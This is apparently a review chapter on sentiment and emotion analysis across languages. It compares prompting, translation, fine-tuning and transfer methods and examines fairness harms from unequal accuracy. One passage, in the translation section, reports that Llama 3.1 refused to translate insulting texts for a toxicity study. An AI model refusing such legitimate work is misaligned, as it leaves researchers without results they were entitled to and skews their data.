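In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' answers reflect differences in emotional reactions between countries. They used 400 questions in each of six languages, such as how you would feel if you didn't tip the waiter. At least five native speakers from each country chose an emotion or "neutral", and the majority answer became the label. The models, almost all instruction-tuned, were told which country they lived in. For the tipping question, the majority answer was guilt in the United States, Ethiopia, India and Mexico, but neutral in Germany and the United Arab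 Emirates. GPT-4 answered guilt for all six. The human answers varied by country in all seven examples printed in the paper, but GPT-4 gave the same answer for every country in six of them.

Belay and colleagues also grouped the emotions into positive, negative and neutral. The table compares the models' accuracy with that of a program that always answers "neutral", for the three countries where they report the neutral share.

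| Country | Always "neutral" | GPT-4, English prompt | GPT-4, local-language prompt | Best result of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 67% | | 70% |
| United Arab Emirates | 58% | 61% | 54% | 66% |
| Germany | 87% | 48% | 51% | 73% |

On the German data, no model came close to matching the trivial baseline. The models predicted feelings where German annotators mostly reported none. It's unclear how much of this is due to German culture. Most annotators came from an online crowdwork site, and the German ones may have chosen "neutral" more readily for questions that didn't affect them.

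Naming the country in the prompt raised emotion accuracy by only about one point on average across ten models and five non-English languages, according to tables from Belay and colleagues. They report gains of up to 21 points, the largest for GPT-4 in Hindi, but their tables show GPT-4's Hindi accuracy at 41% without the country and 40% with it.

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests stronger instruction-tuned models on a newer benchmark, CEDAR. The benchmark uses only scenarios that seemed likely to provoke different emotions in different cultures. For example, a scene with white lanterns suggests mourning in East Asia but calm or even celebration elsewhere. At least five native speakers per language chose among 14 emotions. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the 1,166 text-only questions in each language.

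| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.8 | 57.5 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Arabic | 49.7 | 51.5 | 46.6 | 44.2 |
| Hindi | 44.0 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 46.1 |
| Spanish | 33.6 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 49.9 |
| Swahili | 38.3 | 46.5 | 50.4 | 41.2 |
| Chinese | 47.5 | 43.1 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| Japanese | 29.6 | 36.3 | 43.0 | 39.7 |

All four models do worse in Japanese than in Swahili, although Japanese has far more web text, so a shortage of training text can't explain the difference. Dai and colleagues found that models choose sadness and embarrassment, which they class as unpleasant but calm emotions, about 20 points less often than Japanese annotators do. Models tend to choose more agitated emotions such as anger or surprise, and Japanese answers seem to fit that tendency least.

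These accuracies overstate how often culture matters in everyday text, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which three language models' predictions differed between languages. Two of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also in the table, so the selection could have affected their scores. Most reviews contain words such as "delicious" or "terrible", which leave much less room for cultural differences in interpretation than a scene with lanterns.

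## Prompting, translation and further training

Naming a country in the prompt barely improved models' guesses about how people there would feel. Other changes to a prompt help more, and they are worth trying first because they take almost no effort. Translating the texts into English takes a little more. Further training requires labelled texts, computing time or both, but it is the only one of these methods that can teach a model a new language.

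### The language and wording of the prompt

Instructions in English usually work at least as well as instructions in the language of the text. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for 28 languages, from German to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. Fluent speakers marked nearly 100,000 texts with any of six emotions they thought the writer felt, so the test covers emotions rather than polarity. Open models generally scored higher with English instructions. The difference was largest in languages such as Hausa, Marathi and Emakhuwa, where Llama 3.3 70B and the older Dolly 12B performed badly with instructions in the language of the text. The exception was Algerian Arabic, where Qwen2.5 72B did better with instructions in Modern Standard Arabic.

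Stronger models seem less sensitive to the language of the instructions. *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges* (2025) reports that English instructions raised GPT-4's F1 on South African tweets by 1.0% in Sepedi and 1.5% in Setswana. On a score of 60, either gain is less than one point.

The wording of a prompt can matter more than its language. On BRIGHTER's English test set, each model's F1 varied by 4 to 8 points across three paraphrases of the same question. Llama 3.3 scored highest with the paraphrase that was worst for Mixtral. A prompt tuned on one model may therefore lose its advantage on another, and tuning requires some labelled texts to test the prompt on.

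Defining the labels is a more dependable way to improve accuracy. In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, Milano, Plum and colleagues (2026) had models sort 1,524 sentences from Luxembourgish news comments by the belief about language that each expressed, such as the belief that immigrants should learn Luxembourgish. The models chose from five such beliefs and a "none" label. Compared with a prompt that only listed the labels, one that also included detailed descriptions and examples raised macro-F1 by 13 points for OpenAI's o3, 15 for GPT-4o-mini and 19 for GPT-4o. The descriptions alone produced most of that gain, and they require no labelled data, only someone who can write down what the annotators had in mind. Descriptions should also help with sentiment labels such as "ambivalent" or "neutral", which annotators in different projects define differently.

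A rule that helps human annotators can mislead a model. Milano and colleagues explained that writers often signal national identity with "we". The annotators treated this as one clue among several, but some models labelled almost any sentence containing "we" or "our" as a statement about identity.

The next most expensive option is to include solved examples in the prompt. *BRIGHTER* found that most models stopped improving after about four examples, but it tested this only in English. Four is probably too few for opinion extraction, where the model also has to learn from the examples which words the annotators mark.

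### Reasoning before answering

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Shen and Devaraj (2026), in *Cost-effective sentiment analysis with chain-of-thought*, had the model list the words that signal sentiment, look for negations and contrasts, check for sarcasm or unstated opinions, and then choose a label. They kept the most common of five answers per text both with and without these steps, so the voting can't explain the difference in accuracy. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

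| Test | Language | Direct answer | With the four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | English | 94.8 | 97.2 |
| IMDB, film reviews | English | 94.1 | 96.8 |
| ChnSentiCorp, mixed reviews | Chinese | 94.5 | 96.1 |
| Weibo, social media | Chinese | 76.5 | 79.8 |

Reasoning improved the labels by an average of about 2.5 points in both English and Chinese, so it did not narrow the gap between the two languages, neither of which is low-resource.

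Generating several chains of reasoning per review also costs more. If each chain takes 100 tokens, five chains for each of a million reviews would have cost $15,000 in output tokens at GPT-4 Turbo's price in January 2025, compared with about $60 for a single two-token label per review. Shen and Devaraj recommend a cheaper model, Qwen2.5 72B, which was 1.8 points less accurate than GPT-4 on SST-2 with the same prompt but slightly more accurate on both Chinese tests.

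Weak models may gain little from reasoning. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) compares prompts on mental health texts in several languages. In a Russian dataset, reasoning raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.72 with examples to 0.80, while an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model stayed at 0.35. In Thai, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did very slightly worse with reasoning than with examples. The researchers machine-translated these texts into English and back, so the scores may not hold for text as people originally write it.

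Some people go further and have the model reason in English. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested this on Kazakh and Mongolian with 50 questions about facts, logic, technical terms and culture, none about sentiment. Prompts in Kazakh or Mongolian told the model to translate each question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. An automatic grader scored each answer for accuracy, fluency and completeness. The table gives the scores as percentages of the maximum.

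| Models | English | Kazakh, direct | Kazakh, via English | Mongolian, direct | Mongolian, via English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five mainly English models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 79.7 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

Translating the text into English first raised scores by 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which were trained on a lot of Chinese as well as English. It slightly lowered the scores of the five models trained mainly on English. Beibitkhan suggests that these five models already use English internally, so an explicit translation adds nothing. That is plausible, but the evidence that models "think in English" varies a lot with the research method.

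The gains are also small in absolute terms. Qwen3 and DeepSeek together gave 100 answers in each condition, worth up to 600 points in total, so a gain of 2.2% is about 13 points. Raising two answers from zero to full marks would add almost as much.

When the output is a sentiment label, the final translation back is unnecessary and fluency doesn't matter. Accuracy alone, averaged over all eight models, rose by 1.6 points in Kazakh and 2.1 in Mongolian. Reasoning in English therefore seems to help modestly at best, and to be more useful for a model that is weak in the language but can still translate from it. However, Aya Expanse, a model trained for many languages, often answered Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz, and no instruction fixed this.

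### Translating the text first

A separate translation system can do the reading instead. The user translates each review into English and then runs an English classifier or a language model on the translation. The result depends on how often the translation keeps the sentiment. If it does so for a share t of the reviews, the accuracy of the whole procedure is roughly

t × E + (1 − t) × L

where E is the accuracy on English text and L is the accuracy on reviews whose sentiment the translation has lost. Translating beats direct labelling, with accuracy D, if t is greater than (D − L) / (E − L).

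Suppose a model's accuracy is E = 0.85 on translations that keep the sentiment and L = 0.30, about what guessing among three labels would give, on those that lose it. If its accuracy on the original reviews is 0.55, translating them first improves accuracy when more than about 45% of the translations keep the sentiment. If its accuracy on the originals is already 0.80, more than about 91% must keep it. Even mediocre translation can therefore help a model that is weak in the original language. But translation systems also learn from text, so they tend to be weak in the same languages.

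*Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta, is the broadest recent test, covering 17 languages, although it concerns toxic language rather than sentiment. It scores each method by AUC, the probability that the method rates a random toxic text above a random harmless one. In the usual situation, where the available classifiers had been trained on a different kind of text, translating into English and using an English classifier scored higher in 13 of 16 languages. Where a classifier had been trained on the same kind of text in the same language, translating scored higher in only three of seven.

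The first figure somewhat overstates the advantage of translation. The researchers compared the best combination of four translation systems and several English classifiers with the best classifier for the original text, so translation had more candidates and a better chance of a high score. When they used the same multilingual classifier for both routes, translation still did better in 12 of 16 cases.

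Two of the study's findings seem to conflict because they use different baselines. Compared with a small multilingual classifier, translation helped more in languages with more web text. Yet translating and then using an English classifier beat a language model in six of the seven lowest-resource languages. That model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to judge toxicity from instructions alone, while the English classifier had learned from many labelled comments. Access to a good English classifier probably mattered more than Llama's trouble with reading the language. But Llama also did better on translated texts than on the originals in six of the seven languages.

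Models used for translation can also refuse. Llama 3.1 declined to translate some of the insulting texts, which were the ones the classifier was supposed to find. Further training on translation data reduced refusals in every language, and the retrained model translated all the refused texts that human checkers sampled. That training raised AUC mainly in well-covered languages. Reviews contain less abuse, but refusals would tend to remove the angriest ones and make customers look happier than they are.

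Milano and colleagues reached a different conclusion for Luxembourgish, which has about 400,000 speakers. They translated the comments with Google Translate and gave the original and translated comments to the same models. The table shows weighted F1.

| Model | Luxembourgish original | German | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 55.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 50.7 | 49.0 |
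| Qwen3 80B | 50.0 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Magistral Small | 43.6 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 46.2 |

Translating Luxembourgish text into English raised GPT-5's score by 4 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 5. Given these mixed results, Milano and colleagues recommend keeping the original text. They also corrected about 700 translations by hand and saw no clear benefit. GPT-5 scored 3 points higher in English than in Luxembourgish on the uncorrected translations, but less than half a point higher on the corrected ones. The two sets contain different sentences, so this doesn't prove that better translation is useless. Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 8 to 11 points higher in English on the corrected set and only 1 to 2 points higher on the uncorrected set.

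The two studies are compatible. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 are much stronger than Llama 3.1 8B, and Luxembourgish is close to German, so the two stronger models could probably understand most of the comments without translation. In Milano and colleagues' experiment, the same model classified every version, so translation did not allow the use of a better classifier. The labels also depended on details that a translation can easily blur, such as whose language "our language" is.

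Tests on older models show no consistently better approach either. Toukmaji and Flanigan (2025), in *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?*, compared prompting in the original language with translating everything into English for Hausa, Luganda, Kinyarwanda, Burmese and Thai. Their tasks included identifying names of people and places, summarising and mathematics, but not sentiment. Each approach did better in some comparisons, and they could not identify a pattern.

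Translation is less suitable for opinion extraction because the answer has to contain the reviewer's own words. A program would have to find the Thai phrase that corresponds to "the noodle soup" in the English version, and an error in that step would make the answer as wrong as misreading the review would. Translation can also lose meaning. The Nairobi put-down about staying at school reads as friendly advice in English, and a classifier that sees only the English will probably treat it that way.

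### Training without labelled texts in the language

Fine-tuning normally needs labelled examples in the language of the reviews. Fehle and colleagues tried three substitutes for them in six European languages:

- **Other languages:** train on the human-labelled reviews of every language except the one to be tested.
- **Code-switched text:** take labelled English reviews and have a language model replace the key words with their translations. A sentence for German might read "The Bedienung was schrecklich".
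- **Machine translation:** have a language model translate the labelled English reviews completely.

The table shows the average micro-F1 across Czech, German, Spanish, French, Dutch and Russian for finding categories and their polarity. For comparison, it includes two ways of prompting Gemma 3.

| Model | Training data or prompt | Labelled sentences in the tested language | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
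| mBERT | other languages | 0 | 47.6 |
| mBERT | machine-translated English | 0 | 48.4 |
| mBERT | code-switched English | 0 | 50.9 |
| mBERT | same language | 1,162 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | prompt without examples | 0 | 68.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | prompt with 50 examples | 50 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | same language | 1,162 | 73.4 |

For mBERT, code-switched text was the best substitute, even though no one would write such sentences. Fehle and colleagues think varied vocabulary helps small models more than correct grammar does. But none of the substitutes was worth using on this task, since the table shows that Gemma 3 did better with no labelled sentences than mBERT did with 1,162.

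For Llama 3.1, training on the other languages usually worked best. The model scored roughly 73 to 80 on this task without any labelled sentences in the tested language, well above Gemma 3's scores without examples. The advantage over training on code-switched or translated data may come partly from quantity, since the six other languages supplied nearly 7,000 human-labelled sentences, while the code-switched and translated versions all came from the same 1,162 English ones.

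Artificial training data works less well when the model must give longer answers. On all four elements in German, Llama 3.1 scored 53.4 after training on German reviews and 41.1 after training on artificial code-switched ones. Gemma 3 scored 41.5 with 50 German examples in the prompt, about the same as Llama 3.1 trained on the full artificial set.

In *BRIGHTER*, training on related languages also helped only sometimes. Muhammad and colleagues trained five encoder models on all but one language of a family and tested them on the remaining one. The best encoder model beat the best of five prompted language models in five of the 28 languages. One was Tatar, where training on Russian and Ukrainian gave a macro-F1 of 61, compared with 54 for prompting. In Yoruba, Igbo and Emakhuwa, the encoder models scored below 20, probably because their training had included hardly any text in these languages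 or their relatives.

A language model can also write the training examples. Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, had Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models write 100 texts per label in 11 languages, starting from ten real examples per label. Each model then discarded any of its texts that it rated as bad. They trained XLM-R on the remaining texts and compared it with XLM-R trained on 100 real texts per label. The sentiment labels were positive and negative, and the scores are macro-F1.

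| Training texts for XLM-R | Average, 11 languages | German | Slovenian | Swahili | Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 78.3 | 65.8 | 83.4 | 75.1 | 58.8 |
| Generated from real examples in the language | 71.6 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 54.4 |
| Generated from English examples | 66.0 | 67.9 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 41.5 |

In German, training on artificial texts worked as well as training on real ones. In Swahili, performance was 15 points lower with artificial texts, and 24 points lower when those texts were generated from English examples, which left the classifier about as accurate as a coin toss. The models that wrote the texts are presumably poor at Swahili. The language of the examples mattered much less for topic classification, so the twenty real examples seem to help with sentiment by showing how people praise and complain in that language.

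This approach makes sense mainly for labeling millions of texts with a small, fast classifier. Combining several kinds of borrowed data may help further. Chen reports that a method combining augmented data with transfer between languages beat earlier methods by an average of 7.35 F1 points across 11 languages, with the largest gains in languages with fewer resources.

### Going through a related language

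If a few hundred labelled texts exist, a model can practise on a related language before it sees them. Darnoto and Firmawan (2026), in *Language-Similarity-Guided Transfer Fine-Tuning of Pre-trained Transformer Models for Sentiment Analysis*, did this with the 12 languages of NusaX, the parallel set of Indonesian reviews:

1. Cut a 500-word sample of each language into trigrams, overlapping groups of three characters. Indonesian "bagus" ("good") gives "bag", "agu" and "gus".
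2. For each pair of languages, divide the number of trigrams that occur in both samples by the number that occur in either.
3. Choose the most similar language as the intermediate one. Train the model on its 700 labelled reviews for three passes, and then on the 700 reviews in the language of interest for five.

This raised macro-F1 in 44 of 48 combinations of model and language. The average gain was 13.7 points for XLM-R, 7.4 for NusaBERT, and 2.3 each for IndoBERT and mBERT. IndoBERT, which was trained only on Indonesian, still had the highest average, at 80.3.

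XLM-R lost 8 points in Javanese with Sundanese as the intermediate language. After ordinary training, it scored only 48 in Sundanese. Darnoto and Firmawan conclude that an intermediate language helps only if the model already handles it reasonably well.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the relationship between the languages. The reviews in NusaX are translations of one another, so the second stage of training repeats the reviews and labels from the first stage in another language. Three more passes over the data might have helped anyway. XLM-R clearly needed more training, since it averaged only 58 without the first stage and still only 72 with it. Logistic regression had done at least as well in the original NusaX experiments, though on a different split of the data.

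Darnoto and Firmawan tested whether choosing a language by similarity matters. They report that it did better in eight of 12 languages than always using Indonesian, with the largest advantage, 4.1 points, in Acehnese. But their method also chose Indonesian for Acehnese and seven other languages. The two procedures should have been identical for those eight languages, so the 4.1 points must come from random variation between training runs or a mistake. This suggests that differences of a few points in this experiment mean little.

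They also examined which words IndoBERT relied on. Place names such as "bogor", numbers and restaurant vocabulary often influenced the label more than emotive words did. These words survive translation almost unchanged, so a model can learn from the Indonesian reviews that "bogor" tends to appear in positive reviews and apply this in Toba Batak. Reviews originally written in Toba Batak would offer fewer such shortcuts, and the benefit of training on Indonesian first might be smaller.

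### Models for one language

For a well-covered language, the simplest way to improve a small classifier is to start from a model that specialises in that language, such as ruBERT, whose developers trained mBERT further on Russian text. Fehle and colleagues found that such models outperformed multilingual ones by an average of 3.3 F1 points at finding categories, 5.6 when the model also had to give the polarity, and 8.5 when it had to name the target as well. These gains are for encoder models and for T5, a family of small text-generating models.

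English contributes a lot to the 8.5-point gain. A T5 model trained on English scored 70.6, compared with 50.4 for its multilingual counterpart. If the 8.5 is a plain average over the six languages that had their own T5 model, the other five gained about 6 points on average. There was no Czech T5 to test, and most of the world's languages have no single-language model of this kind, so this remedy is least available for the languages with the largest gaps.

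Where no such model exists, developers can build one as ruBERT's developers did, by training a multilingual model further on the language. *TigCLaF* (Gebremeskel, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combined several techniques for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, including extending the tokenizer so that common Tigrinya words and word parts become single tokens. Developers often set each new token's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the pieces it replaces, then adjust it through further training.

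Continued pretraining has the model predict words in ordinary, unlabelled Tigrinya text. Gebremeskel and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on labelled reviews with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. A weight table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA represents the correction as the product of two narrow tables, for example 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together have about 131,000 numbers to train, less than 1% as many.

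Gebremeskel and colleagues' model combines a new tokenizer with a list of Tigrinya words and their sentiment, which it receives alongside the text. On a new dataset of 30,000 Tigrinya texts, its accuracy and macro-F1 were up to 7% higher than those of multilingual models. The researchers credit this gain to the word list, so it isn't evidence that the tokenizer helped. Labelled data for Tigrinya is less scarce than it was. *TIGSEN* (2026) provides 68,596 labelled texts from social media, news and reviews, and tests transfer from English and Amharic.

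Continued pretraining can also make models worse. Toukmaji and Flanigan trained Llama 2 7B and two other English-centred models further on text in each of the five languages they studied. In other runs they also replaced the tokenizer or trained on machine-translated instructions. All three approaches usually gave worse results than prompting the original models. The retrained models often gave answers that weren't among the permitted labels, a sign of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities.

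They also predicted the text of the prompts less well than before, which is odd after extra training on that language and may mean that the training went badly. The models date from 2023, and newer ones could behave differently.

In the experiments where extra text did help, including Putri's adapters for Indonesian local languages, researchers also trained the model on labelled sentiment examples. Continued pretraining can make a model worse at following instructions, but the labelled examples teach it the task again. A model used only through prompts gets no such training, so continued pretraining is a safer choice for building a dedicated classifier than for improving a general assistant.

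### Choosing by the amount of data

Whatever the remedy, the first labelled texts should go into a test set, because without one nobody can tell whether a change helped. Native speakers should label it without seeing a model's answers. With 200 texts and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is about six points either way. Comparing two methods on the same texts is more precise, but small differences can still be due to chance. If the methods disagree on 30 of the 200 texts, and the new one is right on 20 of those and the old one on 10, the new method has gained five points. Two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Many of the gains above are smaller than five points.

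| Data in the language | What to try first | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Test set only, and a strong model reads the language | English instructions with a definition of each label | a good prompt for one model may suit another badly |
| Test set only, and models read the language badly | translation into English, then a good English classifier | lost tone, refusals, no exact wording for opinion extraction |
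| 20 to 60 labelled texts | examples in the prompt, or a few in the language added to a large English training set | a few texts may not cover all labels or topics |
| Several hundred to a few thousand labelled texts | fine-tuning a multilingual language model | for whole categories it may barely beat 50 examples in a prompt |
| Few labels but millions of words of ordinary text | continued pretraining, then fine-tuning on the labels | forgetting, and little gain if the text is all of one kind |

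The result in the third row depends on the task. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning Llama 3 on 60 extra customer calls helped it far more than putting those calls in the prompt helped GPT-4. Examples in the prompt help much more with opinion extraction.

In the fourth row, the length of the answer matters most. Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on 1,162 sentences beat Gemma 3 prompted with 50 examples by only one point on categories and polarity, but Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on 1,264 sentences led by 12 points on German quadruples. Someone who wants only positive and negative labels can therefore often rely on prompting and spend the annotation budget on a larger test set.

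A language such as Buginese, with almost no digital text, fits none of these rows well. Models can't interpret it, there is too little text to train a translation system, and even its Wikipedia was too small to train a useful adapter. Until someone collects more text, the best option may be a simple word-based classifier trained on a few hundred labelled reviews.

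## What unequal accuracy does to the people whose texts are analysed

Companies, governments and social media platforms act on sentiment labels, so people get worse treatment when they write in a language where the model makes more mistakes. Researchers have documented these mistakes well, along with some biases between groups who share a language. They have rarely studied how a wrong label affected the person who wrote the text, so most of the harms described here are plausible but undocumented.

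### Missed complaints in customer feedback

Suppose a company receives 1,000 messages in each of two languages, A and B, and 300 of the messages in each language are complaints. A model flags the messages it classifies as complaints, and staff reply only to those. The model's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of complaints it flags, and its specificity is the share of other messages it leaves unflagged. The model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in language A, compared with 0.60 and 0.90 in language B.

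| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints flagged | 270 | 180 |
| Complaints missed | 30 | 120 |
| Other messages flagged by mistake | 35 | 70 |
| Reported complaint rate | 30.5% | 25% |
| Share of flagged messages that are complaints | 89% | 72% |

A manager who sees only the reported rates would conclude that customers in language B are slightly happier. Both rates are close to the true 30%, yet 40% of the people who complained in language B get no reply. The rate for B is close because 70 false alarms offset more than half of the 120 missed complaints. A worse model that raised 120 false alarms would report exactly 30% and still miss the same 120 people.

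The company can correct the total if it knows the two error rates. The reported rate r depends on the true rate p, the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp:

r = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives

p = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For language B this is (0.25 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula can't identify which of the 750 unflagged messages are the 120 missed complaints, so it corrects the manager's estimate without helping the customers who sent them.

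It also requires people to label messages in each language, because that is the only way to measure sensitivity and specificity. With 200 labelled messages in language B, 60 of them complaints, the corrected rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Counting complaints by hand in a new random sample of 200 messages would give a margin of about six points, so it is simpler and more precise for a single estimate.

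A weak model also understates change. If complaints rise from 30% to 40% in both language A and language B, the reported rate rises by 8.5 points in A but 5 in B, because the true change is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. An alert set to go off at a rise of seven points would detect the increase in A but miss it in B.

The model may also miss complaints from the same customers repeatedly, because if it misses one due to slang or indirect wording, it will probably miss the writer's next one too. If the errors were independent, a customer in language B who complained three times would have about a 6% chance (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) of being missed every time, but the real chance could be much closer to 40%.

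### Why an average over languages hides the gap

One way to test whether a model treats groups fairly is to require equal error rates, meaning the same sensitivity and the same specificity in every group. The model in the example fails this test because its sensitivity differs by 30 points between the two languages and its specificity by 5. Another way is to measure worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where it is lowest. The model labels 93.5% of messages correctly in language A and 81% in language B, so its worst-group accuracy is 81%.

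If nine out of ten messages are in language A, where accuracy is 93.5%, and the rest are in language B, where it is 81%, the overall accuracy is about 92%, which hides the lower accuracy in B. A team judged on overall accuracy could also put its effort into the wrong language, because raising accuracy in A to 95% would add 1.35 points to the overall figure, while raising it in B to 90% would add only 0.9. Giving every language the same weight can still hide a low score when there are many languages. With 19 languages at 90% and one at 50%, the plain average is 88%.

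Both fairness measures have weaknesses. A company could equalise the error rates by making the model worse in language A, which would help nobody. That wouldn't raise worst-group accuracy, but this measure can mislead when one class is common. A program that flagged nothing in language B would score 70%, so 81% sounds better than it is. For complaints, the lowest sensitivity in any language would be a more useful figure.

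Worst-group scores are also partly due to chance. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in each of 20 languages, and each test had only 100 texts, the lowest of the 20 scores would typically be about 73%. A company should therefore retest the worst language on new texts before concluding that the gap is real.

### Monitoring public opinion

When a government uses sentiment analysis to follow public opinion, errors distort its picture of what a language community thinks. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research organisation in Riga, has published two evaluations of models for this kind of work.

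In the first, Barbu, Banerjee and colleagues (*AI in Support of StratCom*, 2025) gave five models news articles about the 2023 damage to a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia. The models had to pick out people, organisations, places and events, link each one to an aspect from a fixed list, and give the polarity. They also had to quote a passage from the article and explain the choice. The researchers had no reference answers, so they read each output and marked it wrong if any part was flawed. The table shows their total counts across all entity types.

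| Model | English: correct / returned | Share | Latvian: correct / returned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36 / 42 | 86% | 80 / 85 | 94% |
| Mistral Large | 117 / 123 | 95% | 223 / 314 | 71% |
| Mistral Nemo | 66 / 89 | 74% | 109 / 127 | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72 / 81 | 89% | 109 / 131 | 83% |
| Gemini Pro | 71 / 99 | 72% | 197 / 224 | 88% |

Barbu and colleagues conclude that the models offer more limited help in Latvian, but on this task three of the five gave a higher share of correct answers in Latvian than in English. The counts don't support a firm conclusion either way, because there were 19 English articles and only four Latvian ones, and two people checked the English answers but only one checked the Latvian ones. GPT-4 returned twice as many opinions from the four Latvian articles as from the 19 English ones, so the two tests clearly weren't alike.

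More importantly, the researchers counted wrong answers but not missed opinions. They note that GPT-4 was cautious in Latvian and identified fewer aspects than the other models, which raises its score on a test like this. In the complaint example, the equivalent figures would be 89% and 72%, the shares of flagged messages that are complaints. These figures don't count the 120 people whose complaints the model missed.

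In the second, more careful evaluation, *Understanding LLM Performance Gaps*, Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Vaškevičius and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,000 texts each in English, Lithuanian and Russian from Lithuanian news sites and social media comments. Three trained annotators per language labelled the texts and settled disagreements by discussion. The best macro-F1 on sentiment was 0.79 ± 0.10 in Lithuanian, 0.70 ± 0.13 in English and 0.68 ± 0.04 in Russian. These margins of error overlap, so the order of the three languages is uncertain. Fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did better than GPT-4.1 with prompts.

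The second evaluation matters for policy because it suggests that a thousand well-labelled texts and a small model can already achieve a lot. According to IES (2026), a research institute in Lublin, the Lithuanian economy ministry announced a call for proposals worth over €12 million in May 2024 to support AI for the Lithuanian language. One aim is to train models for tasks such as sentiment analysis, at which general-purpose models tend to do poorly.

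Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which 1,200 Russian posts against NATO circulate during a military exercise, the monitoring tool recognises 680 of them, and analysts miss a coordinated campaign. They attribute the 520 missed posts to the measured nine-point gap between Russian and English, but nine points of 1,200 posts is only 108. They also write that the gap would cause over 300 more errors per 1,000 posts than in English. A nine-point gap implies about 90, while 300 is roughly the total number of errors in Russian.

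They recommend that analysts check the tools separately in each language, review 50% more of the Russian content by hand and adjust the alert thresholds for Russian. These steps make sense for an agency that wants to miss less. But being missed by a monitoring tool doesn't obviously harm the people who write the posts, and a lower threshold would show analysts more harmless posts by Russian speakers. Equalising the rate of missed posts across languages could therefore widen the gap in false alarms.

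### Content moderation and words that signal identity

In content moderation, sentiment is usually one signal among several. For example, a platform might score each post for abuse from 0 to 1, add 0.2 if the sentiment is negative, and hide any post whose total is above 0.7 until someone reviews it. A harmless post with an abuse score of 0.55 would stay up if its sentiment were labelled neutral and be hidden if it were labelled negative. If certain names or family words make a negative label more likely, the platform will hide more posts by people who use them.

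Das, Guha and colleagues (2024), in *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing*, tested 13 publicly available Bengali sentiment tools for bias, using sentences that differed in the gender, religion or nationality they signalled. For example, two versions of "I talked to elder sister yesterday" differed only in the word for elder sister, which is "didi" among Bengali Hindus and "apa" among Bengali Muslims. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), one tool scored the "didi" version at 0.00003 and the "apa" version at 0.99.

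In a later audit, *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) looked for the source of such biases. They fine-tuned two encoder models, mBERT and the Bengali-only BanglaBERT, on each of the 19 Bengali sentiment datasets they found. The table shows how many of the tools and models consistently gave higher scores to each group.

| Group with higher scores | 13 public tools (2024) | 38 fine-tuned models (2025) |
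|---|---|---|
| Female | 5 | 9 |
| Male | 4 | 23 |
| Hindu | 4 | 9 |
| Muslim | 5 | 23 |
| Bangladeshi | 10 | 19 |
| Indian | 2 | 10 |

No group is disadvantaged by every tool, so how a person is treated depends largely on which tool a platform installs. The tool in the "elder sister" example gave lower scores to Muslim identities on average, so the example is not typical of it. BanglaBERT usually produced less biased models than mBERT, but none of the datasets was free of bias. Neither audit found a clear link between a tool's bias and its developers' gender, religion or nationality.

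These counts show how often a bias appears but not how large it is. The nationality results in the 2024 audit are also weaker evidence than the others. Many of the sentences used signal nationality only through regional vocabulary, such as the word for water, and they also differ in content. A tool could score the Bangladeshi sentences higher because they describe more pleasant things.

Checking for such biases takes local knowledge. *Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali* (2026) reports that methods designed to detect gender bias in English work poorly in Bengali. To learn what bias looks like in Bengali, the researchers did fieldwork in rural and low-income areas.

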